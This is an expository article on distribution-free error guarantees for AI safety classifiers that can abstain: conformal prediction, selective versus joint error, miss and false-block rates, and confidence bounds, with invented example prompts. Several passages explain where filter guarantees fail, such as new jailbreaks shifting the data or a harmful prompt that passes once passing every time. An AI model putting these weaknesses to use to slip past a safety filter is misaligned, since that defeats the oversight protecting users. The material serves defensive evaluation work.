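# Distribution-free error guarantees for AI safety classifiers that may abstain

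## What is a classifier that may abstain, and what makes a guarantee distribution-free?

A safety classifier is a model that sorts the inputs or outputs of an AI system into harmful and benign. For example, a filter between a chatbot and its users might score each prompt from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that harm is more likely. It passes prompts that score 0.20 or lower to the chatbot, blocks those that score 0.80 or higher, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The classifier abstains on the prompts it sends to the reviewer, meaning that it labels them neither harmful nor benign. Other systems send such cases to a stronger and more expensive model, or apply a default action such as a refusal.

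Reviewing the cases on which a classifier abstains costs money, so abstention is worthwhile only if the remaining verdicts are reliable. Distribution-free methods aim to quantify that reliability by using a labelled sample to compute an upper limit on an error rate for future cases. The limit holds for any data distribution and any model, however poor, provided that future cases are generated in the same way as the sample.

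Ten made-up prompts show the quantities involved.

| Prompt | Score | Truth | Action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | benign | pass | right |
| 2 | 0.05 | benign | pass | right |
| 3 | 0.09 | benign | pass | right |
| 4 | 0.14 | harmful | pass | wrong |
| 5 | 0.31 | benign | escalate | none |
| 6 | 0.48 | harmful | escalate | none |
| 7 | 0.66 | benign | escalate | none |
| 8 | 0.83 | harmful | block | right |
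| 9 | 0.91 | harmful | block | right |
| 10 | 0.97 | harmful | block | right |

The cut-offs 0.20 and 0.80 are the thresholds. The filter gives a verdict on seven prompts of ten, so its answered share is 70%. One of those seven verdicts is wrong, which makes the selective error, the error rate among answered cases only, one in seven or about 14%. Without the option to abstain, and with a single cut-off at 0.50, the filter would also pass prompt 6 and block prompt 7, for three errors in ten. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, define both quantities as probabilities over all the cases a system will meet: the answered share is the probability that the system answers, and the selective error is the probability that it is wrong given that it answers. The fractions in the table only estimate them. (Many papers call the answered share "coverage"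 and the selective error "selective risk".)

Moving a threshold so that the filter answers fewer prompts usually lowers the selective error, but it can also raise it. If the operator lowers the passing threshold to 0.10, prompt 4 goes to the reviewer, the answered share falls to 60% and the selective error falls to zero. If the operator instead raises the blocking threshold to 0.95, prompts 8 and 9 go to the reviewer, although the filter had classified both correctly. One of the five remaining answers is wrong, so the selective error rises to 20%.

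### Chow's rule

The classical way to set the thresholds is to assign a penalty to each outcome and minimize the average penalty. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the optimal rule for a recognition system that may reject a case. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) sets out a version in which the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and a fixed amount c for an abstention. If p is the probability of the most likely label, answering with that label has an average penalty of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is at most c, that is, when p is at least 1 − c.

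With c = 0.2, the rule is to answer when one label has a probability of at least 0.8. The filter above follows this rule if its score is the true probability of harm. With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half, so a system should never abstain if an abstention counts as more than half an error.

The same comparison works when the penalties are unequal, as they normally are for a safety filter. Suppose the penalty is 10 for passing a harmful prompt, 1 for blocking a benign one and 0.2 for a review. Passing a prompt whose probability of harm is h then carries an average penalty of 10h, so the filter should pass only prompts with h of at most 0.02. The blocking threshold stays at 0.80. Of the ten prompts in the table, only the first would now pass without a review.

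All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. If they are, the operator can find the error rate without labels, because each answered case is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the average of these probabilities is the selective error. For the seven answered prompts in the table, the average is 0.59/7, or 8.4%. Chow made the related point that the error rate of the optimal system follows from how often it rejects.

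A real filter has only a model's estimates, so the argument gives no guarantee for it. Suppose that prompts using a new way of wording harmful requests get scores near 0.05, but a quarter of them are harmful. The filter passes them all, with a computed error of about 5% and an actual error of 25%. The calculation uses no labels, so it cannot reveal the gap. This is a plausible case. The standard measure of confidence for a neural classifier is its highest softmax output. Softmax is the function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. Rabanser reports that this measure has proved overconfident on ambiguous, hard-to-classify and unrecognisable inputs. That finding concerns classifiers in general, but people who try to get past a safety filter have good reason to send it such inputs.

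Developers can rescale the outputs to bring them closer to observed frequencies. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the raw outputs by a single constant fitted on held-out data. As Rabanser notes, this leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so if the two-label filter above ranks a harmful prompt below a benign one, the harmful prompt will still rank below it after scaling. Rescaling also does not bound the remaining error.

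### The calibration set and exchangeability

Distribution-free methods instead use the score only to order the cases, and they get the error rate from labelled examples, called the calibration set. The developers must not have trained the model on these examples. A model tends to do better on its training cases than on new ones, so an error rate measured on them would be too low. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses about 500 calibration cases in its introductory example.

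The calibration cases and the cases that come later must together be exchangeable. A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but it does not require independence.

A shuffled pool is the standard example. Suppose we draw the ten prompts in the table at random, one at a time, without replacement. The draws depend on each other. Five of the ten prompts are harmful, so if the first one drawn is harmful, the chance that the next is harmful drops from 5/10 to 4/9. Still, every order of the ten is equally likely. If the first nine serve as the calibration set and the tenth as the new case, only chance determines which prompt is the new case.

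A stream of prompts in time order lacks this symmetry. Suppose an operator calibrates on prompts from March and runs the filter in April, and a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety measures) starts to circulate on April 1. Harmful prompts with low scores then cluster at the end of the sequence, and the same sequence with those prompts moved to the beginning would be far less probable. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example from weather forecasting, where temperature readings close together in time are correlated and therefore not exchangeable.

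A developer can produce exchangeability in an experiment without having it in deployment. If the developer pools data from March and April, shuffles it, and then splits it, the two halves are exchangeable by construction. The guarantee will hold in that test, but the test is no evidence that it will hold in May. Zhou and Wang make the same distinction using image generators instead of months. They split a collection of real and AI-generated images once at random, and once so that the test images come from generators absent from the calibration set. Only the random split satisfies the exchangeability assumption. Any shift, meaning a difference between calibration data and deployed traffic, can invalidate the guarantee.

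### The rank argument

The simplest distribution-free method is split conformal prediction, called "split" because it keeps the training and calibration data separate. It outputs a prediction set, which contains the labels it cannot rule out for a case. For the filter, this set can be {benign}, {harmful}, both labels or neither.

The method starts from a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a label fits a case. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gives the label. Prompt 4 in the table is harmful but has a harm score of only 0.14, so the nonconformity score of its true label is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. Prompt 1 is benign and has a harm score of 0.02, so the model gives its true label a probability of 0.98, and the nonconformity score is 0.02.

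Suppose we compute the nonconformity score of each of 99 calibration prompts under its true label. A new prompt also has a score under its true label, although nobody knows that label yet. Assume that no two of these 100 scores are equal. Because the 100 prompt-label pairs are exchangeable, the new score has a 1/100 chance of holding each rank from smallest to largest, and so a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This happens exactly when it does not exceed the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores.

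That 90th number is the threshold, q. The prediction set for a new prompt contains every label whose nonconformity score is at most q. By the argument just given, the set contains the true label with 90% probability, which is called the set coverage.

For n calibration cases and a target error rate α, the new number is at most the k-th smallest calibration number with probability k/(n + 1). The smallest k that brings this to 1 − α is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so that

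1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the limits are 90% and 91%. Ties between scores can only raise the probability, so the lower limit still holds when there are ties, but the upper limit holds only if ties are broken at random. The "+ 1" matters with small samples. For n = 100, the 90th smallest score would give a probability of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the formula uses the 91st. When α is very small, k can exceed the number of scores. With α = 0.001 and 99 cases, for example, k would have to be 100. Angelopoulos and colleagues then set the threshold to infinity, so every set contains every label and the guarantee holds but is useless.

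Suppose that q comes out at 0.70. "Benign" then stays in the set for harm scores up to 0.70, and "harmful" for harm scores from 0.30 upwards. Below 0.30 the set is {benign} and the system passes the prompt, above 0.70 it is {harmful} and the system blocks it, and in between both labels remain and the prompt goes to the reviewer. The conformal method has produced a three-way filter of the same form as before, with thresholds that come from labelled data. (If q falls below one half, some prompts get an empty set, which a system can also treat as an abstention.)

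The rank argument also works within a single class. Angelopoulos and Bates apply it to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, scored by an existing toxicity model called Detoxify. They calibrate on non-toxic comments only and set the threshold at the same rank as above, with α = 0.1. The filter will then flag at most 10% of future non-toxic comments on average. It caught 70% of the toxic ones. The guarantee covers only the false alarms, while the 70% is a measurement that depends on how good the toxicity model is.

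### What "distribution-free" leaves out and what it requires

Angelopoulos and Bates use "distribution-free" for methods that assume nothing about the model or the form of the data distribution and are valid for finite samples. They add that statisticians also use the term for older techniques, such as the bootstrap, that are valid only as the sample size approaches infinity.

A developer who does assume a form might suppose that the harm scores of benign prompts follow a bell curve, and use its mean and spread to compute the score that only 1% of them exceed. This threshold lies in the tail, so if the real distribution has a longer tail than the bell curve, more than 1% of benign prompts will exceed it. The rank argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. If the filter's score were pure noise, evenly spread between 0 and 1, then with α = 0.1 and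 a large calibration set, q would be near 0.9 and the system would escalate about 80% of all prompts. It would pass or block the other 20% at random and be wrong on half of them. The set coverage would still be 90%, because every escalated prompt counts as a success. For the same reason, the coverage guarantee does not limit the selective error to 10%.

Of the three remaining requirements, the literature discusses exchangeability most. Another is correct labels. The proof takes the calibration labels as given, so if annotators systematically mark some kind of harmful prompt as benign, the guarantee only covers agreement with the annotators. This is a real restriction because people disagree about what counts as harmful, and more calibration data does not remove it.

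The third is that the developers settle the model, the nonconformity score and the target α before they calibrate. Suppose engineers look through the 99 calibration prompts, add a keyword list that repairs three errors, and recompute the threshold on the same 99. The filter now fits those prompts better than new ones, so a new prompt tends to rank higher than it would by chance, and the 90% guarantee no longer follows. The engineers need fresh calibration cases. An older variant, full conformal prediction, needs no separate calibration set because it adds the new case to the training data with each candidate label in turn. This treats all n + 1 cases alike, but it requires retraining the model for every candidate label of every new case, which is hardly practical for a large neural filter.

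Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the guarantee is marginal, meaning that the probability is an average over the draw of both the calibration set and the new case. An unlucky calibration set of 99 prompts can give a threshold with a true set coverage below 90%, so a guarantee for the particular set an operator holds also requires a confidence bound. The probability is also averaged over all kinds of prompt, so the guarantee is met if set coverage is 93% on the nine tenths of traffic in English and 63% on the rest.

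### History

Chow wrote about the reject option in 1957 and again in 1970. Conformal prediction arose separately. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed it between 1996 and 1999 from ideas about random sequences that Vovk had studied under Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow. It is mathematically close to the work on tolerance intervals that Samuel Wilks, Abraham Wald and John Tukey did in the 1940s. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman added the split version in 2002. Research on abstention continued separately. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener gave it a general theory in *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (2010), in which a second function decides whether the classifier answers. Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the approach to deep neural networks in 2017.

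## Which error does the guarantee bound?

A certificate states that a named error rate is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. One filter has several error rates, and they can differ by a factor of nearly a thousand because they divide the mistakes by different numbers of cases. The ten prompts of the previous section give these values:

| Measure | Definition | Ten prompts |
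|---|---|---|
| Selective error | P(wrong, given answered) | 1 of 7, or 14% |
| Joint error | P(answered and wrong) | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Miss rate | P(passed, given harmful) | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| False-block rate | P(blocked, given benign) | 0 of 5, or 0% |
| Set coverage | P(the prediction set contains the true label) | 9 of 10, or 90% |

The filter's only mistake is passing prompt 4, which is harmful. Set coverage treats a review as a set containing both labels, so that set always includes the true one.

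### From joint error to selective error

If c is the answered share, then

selective error = joint error / c.

If the filter answers a share c of prompts, a joint error of at most α allows a selective error of up to α/c. With α = 5% and c = 20%, a quarter of the answers can be wrong. If the filter answers only 5% of prompts, all of its answers can be wrong and the bound still holds. Conversely, a selective error of at most α guarantees a joint error of at most αc, which is no larger than α.

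An operator can meet any joint-error target by answering fewer prompts, without making the answers more accurate. Bai and Jin (2026) make this point in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* about their "marginal deployment risk", which equals the joint error when each answer is either right or wrong. They consider it the natural measure when there is a fixed limit on the number of errors. A joint error of at most 0.1% over a million prompts means at most 1,000 wrong verdicts on average, however many prompts the filter answers. When only low-risk cases should get an answer, they recommend a measure of the average risk per answered case, which approaches the selective error as batches grow.

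### From set coverage to selective error

A conformal classifier that answers only when its prediction set holds one label has the same problem. Suppose it has 90% set coverage and gives a single label to 40% of cases and both labels to the rest. Of 10,000 prompts, about 1,000 get a set without the true label. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all 1,000 errors are among the 4,000 single-label sets, and the classifier is wrong on about 25% of the cases it answers.

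Empty sets reduce this figure, because an empty set always lacks the true label and so uses up part of the permitted error. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove the general formula for two labels. If the sets miss the true label with probability ε, then

selective error = (ε − P(empty set)) / P(one label).

If 5% of the sets in the example are empty, the result is 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%. The numerator is the joint error, so this is the α/c relation again. The formula is exact when the method breaks ties at random and receives each true label before the next prediction. With a fixed calibration set, ε is only an upper limit on average, and so is the formula's result. According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, several earlier papers on single-label predictions used incorrect formulas or ignored the difference between an exact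 value and an upper limit.

An operator can estimate the selective error without labelling any new cases. If e of n new prompts receive empty sets and s receive sets with one label, the estimate is (nε − e)/s. It is reliable only if the new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration set.

With a weak score, a classifier might realistically answer 40% of cases. In one experiment, a nearest-neighbour method on a small chemical dataset gave exactly one label to at most about 40% of cases, whatever the value of ε.

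### When harm is rare

A filter with low selective error can also have a high miss rate. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts are harmful. The filter passes 950,000 prompts, including 300 harmful ones, and sends the other 50,000 to reviewers. Its selective error is 300 in 950,000, or about 0.03%, but it misses 300 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 30%.

The error among passed prompts is low mainly because harmful prompts are rare. If the operator removed the filter, the error would be 0.1% and the miss rate 100%. A certificate that at most 0.1% of passed prompts are harmful would therefore be true even without a filter.

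Let π be the prevalence, m the miss rate and p the fraction of benign prompts that the filter passes. Out of all traffic, a fraction πm is harmful and passed, and a fraction (1 − π)p is benign and passed. This gives

error among passed cases = πm / (πm + (1 − π)p).

In the example, π = 0.001, m = 0.3 and p = 949,700/999,000, or about 0.95. To reduce the miss rate to 1% at the same p, the operator would need an error of about one in 95,000 among passed prompts. Because the formula includes the prevalence π, the error among passed prompts changes whenever the prevalence does, even if the filter treats each kind of prompt as before.

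Set coverage has the same weakness. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) gives an example with two classes whose measurements follow bell curves centred at −1 and 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The first class makes up 95% of cases. A rule that always picks the more probable class is right about 96% of the time, so its one-label sets have about 96% set coverage. It labels over 99% of the common class correctly, but only about 32% of the rare class. Because the rare class makes up only 5% of cases, its errors have little effect on the average. The paper therefore recommends a separate bound for each class.

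A bound on the error rate for one class also doesn't limit the error rate for the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two text classifiers built to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material an AI system reads. ProtectAI Guard v2 had a false-positive rate of 4.2% but caught none of the harmful requests in the test. Its developers had trained it for a different kind of attack, which partly excuses the result, but it also caught only 8% of the indirect injections. Deepset v2 detected 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of benign inputs. ProtectAI Guard v2 would therefore look better if a certificate covered only the false-positive rate, and Deepset v2 would look better if it covered only the miss rate.

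A method can improve a classifier's overall accuracy and still make it miss more harmful cases at a low false positive rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared classifiers that write out their reasoning before a verdict with classifiers that do not. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when the threshold allowed only 1% false positives, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of harmful cases without reasoning and 13.8% with it. If the classifier cannot abstain, its miss rates are 60% and 86%.

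### Two thresholds, two bounds

With a single threshold, lowering the miss rate tends to raise the false-block rate. A filter that may abstain has two thresholds, passing prompts that score below a and blocking those that score above b. The miss rate is the fraction of harmful prompts that score below a, and the false-block rate is the fraction of benign prompts that score above b. Each error rate depends on one threshold and one class, so the developer can set a using labelled harmful prompts and b using labelled benign ones.

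For the classifier in *Reasoning's Razor*, the operator could keep threshold b at the score that blocks 1% of benign prompts and reduce threshold a until only 1% of harmful prompts score below it. About 59% of harmful prompts would then go to review, along with every benign prompt that scores between a and b. The classifier would meet both targets, but reviewers might have many prompts to read.

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) studies the general problem, which Lei posed in a similar form in 2014. The classifier uses one region of inputs that could be benign and another of inputs that could be harmful, and it abstains where the two overlap. Each region must contain nearly all cases of its own class, so that the two error rates stay below their targets α₀ and α₁. The aim is to make the overlap as small as possible under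 that constraint. In the two-threshold filter, the benign region is every score up to b, the harmful region is every score from a upwards, and the overlap is the range sent to review.

If the score separates the classes well, a can exceed b, which leaves a range of scores in neither region. Kalan and colleagues allow the classifier to assign such cases to one class by convention, and both error bounds still hold. Sadinle and colleagues object to filling the gap arbitrarily, because a gap can mean that the developer could have asked for lower error rates. They widen the two regions step by step until the gap closes, which can reveal ambiguous cases inside it.

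The miss rate used here divides the number of harmful prompts let through by all harmful prompts, including those sent to review. Hanczar and Dougherty (2008), discussed by Kalan and colleagues, divide by only the harmful prompts that the filter answered. For the ten prompts, this gives a miss rate of one in four instead of one in five. A filter that sends most harmful prompts to review can have a much higher miss rate under the second definition while letting the same number through.

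Bounding the error rate for each class also bounds the joint error at any prevalence. If π is the fraction of prompts that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, the joint error is πm + (1 − π)f. This is a weighted average of the two rates, so it cannot exceed the larger one. But a joint error of at most α allows a miss rate of up to α/π. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, a filter can miss all of them and still meet a joint-error target of 0.1%.

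Even when the error rates for both classes have tight bounds, most blocks can be wrong. Suppose the filter misses 1% of harmful prompts and blocks 1% of benign ones, and that 40% of harmful and 8% of benign prompts fall between the thresholds. On the million prompts above, it passes 10 harmful prompts and sends about 80,000 prompts to review. It blocks 590 harmful prompts and 9,990 benign ones, so 94% of its blocks are wrong. For half the blocks to be right, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.06%.

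*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for defences against deceptive attacks. If 100 of 100,000 interactions are attacks, a defence that stops 90% of the attacks and leaves 99.9% of benign interactions alone has a precision of 47.4%, the share of its interventions that stop an attack. Since operators rarely know the prevalence of attacks exactly, the paper advises reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences.

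### Matching the measure to the claim

A developer who claims that a filter stops nearly all harmful prompts needs a bound on the miss rate, and one who claims that it seldom blocks ordinary users needs a bound on the false-block rate. These two rates are the most informative numbers for a filter in front of a public chatbot, and neither changes when only the share of harmful prompts changes.

The error among passed cases matters to someone who receives only those cases, such as a team that builds a training set from prompts the filter has approved. The error among blocked cases matters if a block has consequences for the user, such as a suspended account.

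Selective error fits the claim that automatic verdicts are reliable enough to use without a reviewer, provided that missed attacks and wrongful blocks are about equally harmful. If missed attacks are much worse, it makes little sense to count the two together. Joint error is suited to limiting the total number of mistakes. Set coverage is useful when a person sees the whole prediction set and chooses from it, but it is little help in judging automatic verdicts unless the share of inputs the classifier answers is also known.

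A filter's miss rate also differs from the whole system's rate of harmful answers, because the chatbot may refuse a prompt that the filter has passed. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied the threshold of a prompt filter called Jev and measured how often the whole system answered. The filter's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught, was highest at a threshold of 0.60. That threshold may not give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable rate of refusals for benign prompts.

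### On average, or with high probability

A bound can hold on average over calibration sets, or it can hold for all but a fraction δ of them. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a simple threshold that shows the difference. This "pessimistic" threshold is set at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the filter misses none of those examples, but that result covers only the data already collected.

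Suppose there are 100 such examples, drawn independently from the same source as future harmful prompts and unused in training. By the rank argument, a new harmful prompt has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all of them, so the miss rate is about 1% on average. But the threshold depends on the single lowest score, which varies a lot between samples. If the true miss rate at some threshold is u, the chance that none of the 100 examples scores below that threshold is (1 − u)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at u = 2.95%, so one calibration set in twenty gives a miss rate above 2.95%. An operator who wants a certificate with δ = 5% can therefore claim a miss rate of at most about 3%, while the average guarantee for the same threshold is 1%.

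Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn the average guarantee for prediction sets into a high-probability one by running the method at a stricter level,

ε′ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h),

where h is the number of calibration cases. With h = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so a developer who wants to promise an error of at most 10% must run the method at 6.1%. If the classifier then gives one label to 40% of cases and no empty sets, its selective error is at most 10/40, or 25%, with 95% probability. The appendix of the paper puts the stricter ε′ in the numerator, which would give 15%. That appears to be a slip, because the result it relies on limits the error of the sets to ε only.

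Both kinds of guarantee are still averages over traffic, so the miss rate depends on the mix of harmful prompts. In the Jev experiments, the answer rate for AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, stayed near zero over a wide range of thresholds. The answer rate for the unsafe prompts in another set, XSTest, changed more with the threshold.

A 1% miss rate is an average over harmful prompts, not the chance that any particular one passes. A filter with fixed thresholds and a deterministic score always treats the same prompt the same way, so a harmful prompt that passes once will pass every time an attacker sends it. Sadinle and colleagues note that a distribution-free guarantee for each individual input must be trivial when inputs vary continuously.

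### BOKBO's theorem

The distinction between joint and selective error can decide whether a published guarantee is correct. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds an option to abstain to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot's software generates several candidate movements and selects one. A small network then gives that movement a risk score s, and the robot executes it only if s is at most a threshold τ. A violation (v = 1) means the movement breaks a safety limit, usually a limit on force. All the experiments ran in simulation.

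Singh and colleagues set τ from n calibration decisions so that

(number of decisions with s ≤ τ and v = 1) / n ≤ ε − 1/(n + 1).

(As printed, their formula selects the smallest such τ, at which the robot would never move. They must mean the largest, since their robot executes most movements.) The left side divides by all n decisions, including those on which the robot would abstain. It therefore estimates the joint error, the probability that the robot executes a movement that violates a limit. In Theorem 1, however, they state a bound on the selective error, P(v = 1, given execution) ≤ ε.

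The proof leaves this gap open. It first shows that the calibration decisions and a new decision are exchangeable, then uses the standard argument for conformal risk control, a method that extends the rank argument from set coverage to other average losses. When applied to the formula above, that argument bounds the average, over all decisions, of a loss that equals 1 when the robot executes a violating movement and 0 otherwise. The next line of the proof states the bound conditional on execution, without dividing by the probability of execution. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also notes that conformal risk control bounds only a non-selective expected loss.

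A risk score that is pure noise gives a counterexample to the theorem. Without abstention, 8.6% of movements in the main test violate a limit. With ε = 5% and n = 375, the right side of the inequality is about 4.7%. The robot satisfies the inequality by executing about 55% of movements, since 8.6% of 55% is 4.7%. But because the score is noise, 8.6% of the executed movements still violate a limit, which is above the theorem's 5% bound.

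Singh and colleagues also tried two scores that had almost no correlation with violations, one based on the model's confidence and the other on disagreement among the candidates. With these scores, the violation rate among executed movements stayed within 5% on only 15% and 12% of random data splits, respectively. A guarantee that holds on average can fail on individual splits, so these figures alone do not refute the theorem, but the counterexample gives reason to expect such results.

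The trained network did much better. It kept the rate within 5% on 86% of splits, with a median of 2.7%, while the robot executed 78% of movements. This is good evidence that the network's score is informative in these simulations, but the calibration formula supports a weaker guarantee of ε/c, where c is the share of movements executed. At 78%, that is about 6.4%. A second version of BOKBO sets a separate threshold for each task, but it has the same gap because it divides by all the calibration decisions for the task.

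Counting only the executed decisions in the denominator would target the right quantity, but it would not by itself repair the proof. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, explain that selecting cases can destroy the exchangeability between calibration cases and a new one. A selection rule that uses only the calibration data treats the new case differently from the rest. They prove that the selected cases remain exchangeable when the rule treats all n + 1 cases alike, and they use this to bound the average loss among answered cases. Their method requires the system to recompute its thresholds for every new case.

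## How is an answering threshold with a guaranteed error rate chosen?

To bound the selective error, a developer counts errors only among the calibration cases that the classifier would answer at a given threshold, converts that count into an upper confidence bound, and adjusts the bound for the number of thresholds tried. The developer then fixes one threshold, which the operator can apply to every later case.

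Suppose a filter's confidence score is the larger of its two label probabilities, and the filter answers only when that score is at least a threshold t. Raising t makes the threshold stricter, so the filter answers less often. Choosing t takes five steps.

1. Freeze the classifier and its score.
2. Fix a grid of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration label.
3. For each threshold, count the calibration cases it answers, n, and the errors among them, x.
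4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the selective error from n and x. For one threshold, this number falls below the true error rate with probability at most δ.
5. Keep the loosest threshold whose bound is at most α, after correcting for the number of thresholds tried. If none passes, the filter abstains on every case.

The grid can still be adapted to the score. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), which certifies rules for stopping a reasoning model early, uses 101 quantiles of the score on training data as candidate thresholds. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses one labelled sample to plan both the score and the order of the thresholds, then certifies on a fresh sample. A poor plan can lead to a less useful threshold, but it doesn't raise the failure probability.

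Here is a made-up run with 1,000 calibration prompts and α = δ = 5%. The last two columns give the Clopper–Pearson bound, explained below, at two failure probabilities.

| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Observed error | Bound at δ = 5% | Bound at δ/5 = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strictest) | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
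| 4 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| 5 (loosest) | 800 | 25 | 3.1% | 4.3% | 4.9% |

Threshold 3 passes because 8 errors in 400 answers give a bound of 3.58%. Threshold 4 has 24 errors in 600 answers, an observed error of 4%, which is below the target, but it fails because its bound is 5.58%. With 600 answers, a threshold passes only if it has at most 20 errors, an observed rate of 3.3%.

These bounds assume that calibration cases are drawn independently from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than the exchangeability that the rank argument required. At a fixed threshold, and given the number of cases the classifier answers, the number of errors among them then follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the selective error. Including several prompts from one conversation would violate the independence assumption. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) has a similar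 problem because one record can contribute several alarms. It therefore also reports a calculation that resamples whole records, but only as a sensitivity check.

### Why a low observed error is not enough

Choosing the loosest threshold whose observed error is below the target, without computing a bound, carries no guarantee. Observed error is a noisy estimate, and this rule favours thresholds where the noise happens to lower it. In the table, the rule would give threshold 5, with an observed error of 3.1%.

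A threshold with a true selective error of 6% misses a 5% target, but it has a 23% chance of producing 20 or fewer errors in 400 answered calibration cases and so appearing to meet the target. If a developer tried ten such thresholds, each on its own sample, the chance that at least one looked acceptable would be 93%. Thresholds tested on the same calibration set share most of their cases, so the chance rises more slowly, but it still rises as more thresholds are tried. In simulations by Zhou and Wang, thresholds chosen by observed error exceeded a 5% target in 49% to 73% of trials.

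An upper confidence bound deals with the noise at a single threshold, and a multiple-testing correction deals with the search.

### Four upper bounds

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the binomial distribution directly. It is the error rate b at which a sample of n answers would have x errors or fewer with probability exactly δ:

Σ (j = 0 to x) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. If the true error rate were above b, x or fewer errors would be even less likely. Software can compute b as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x.

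Hoeffding's bound has a simpler formula:

x/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The second term in Hoeffding's bound is the same whether the observed error is 1% or 50%. Because counts of rare events vary less, this makes the bound looser than it needs to be for a safety filter with a low target error rate. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson bound is never larger than Hoeffding's.

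The empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gave improved constants, replaces this fixed margin with one that depends on the sample standard deviation s:

x/n + s√(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

When errors are rare, s is small and so is the middle term. The last term does not depend on the errors, and it dominates in small samples.

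*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives the fourth bound from a game. To test whether the error rate could be as high as R, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, before each calibration case, that the classifier will be right. With a stake ν, a right answer multiplies the money by 1 + νR and an error multiplies it by 1 − ν(1 − R). The gambler may use only earlier cases to choose ν. If the true error rate is R or more, the bets are fair or worse, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ (20 units when δ = 5%) is at most δ. A gambler who reaches 1/δ can therefore rule out R, and the upper bound is the smallest R ruled out this way.

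The result depends on both the number of errors and the order of the cases. Zhou and Wang shuffle the cases first because sorting them by score would invalidate the argument.

The next table compares the bounds on thresholds 3 and 4 above and gives the smallest "clean" (error-free) sample with which each bound can pass.

| Bound | 8 errors in 400, δ = 5% | 24 errors in 600, δ = 5% | Clean cases, α = δ = 5% | Clean cases, α = 10%, δ = 0.05% |
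|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.6% | 5.6% | 59 | 73 |
| Betting | depends on order | depends on order | 63 | 80 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 6.1% | 7.6% | 174 | 195 |
| Hoeffding | 8.1% | 9.0% | 600 | 381 |

With the Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein bound, threshold 3 would fail too. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, as with a right or wrong verdict, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recommends always using the exact binomial bound. For graded losses, such as error severities between 0 and 1, the binomial formula no longer applies, and the paper recommends the betting bound.

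Empirical results mostly match this ranking. Zhou and Wang simulated samples of 200 cases with a true error rate of 10%. At δ = 5%, the average bound was 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson, 15.6% for betting and 18.7% for Hoeffding. The empirical Bernstein formula gives 20.1% for 20 errors in 200, so it can be looser than Hoeffding's.

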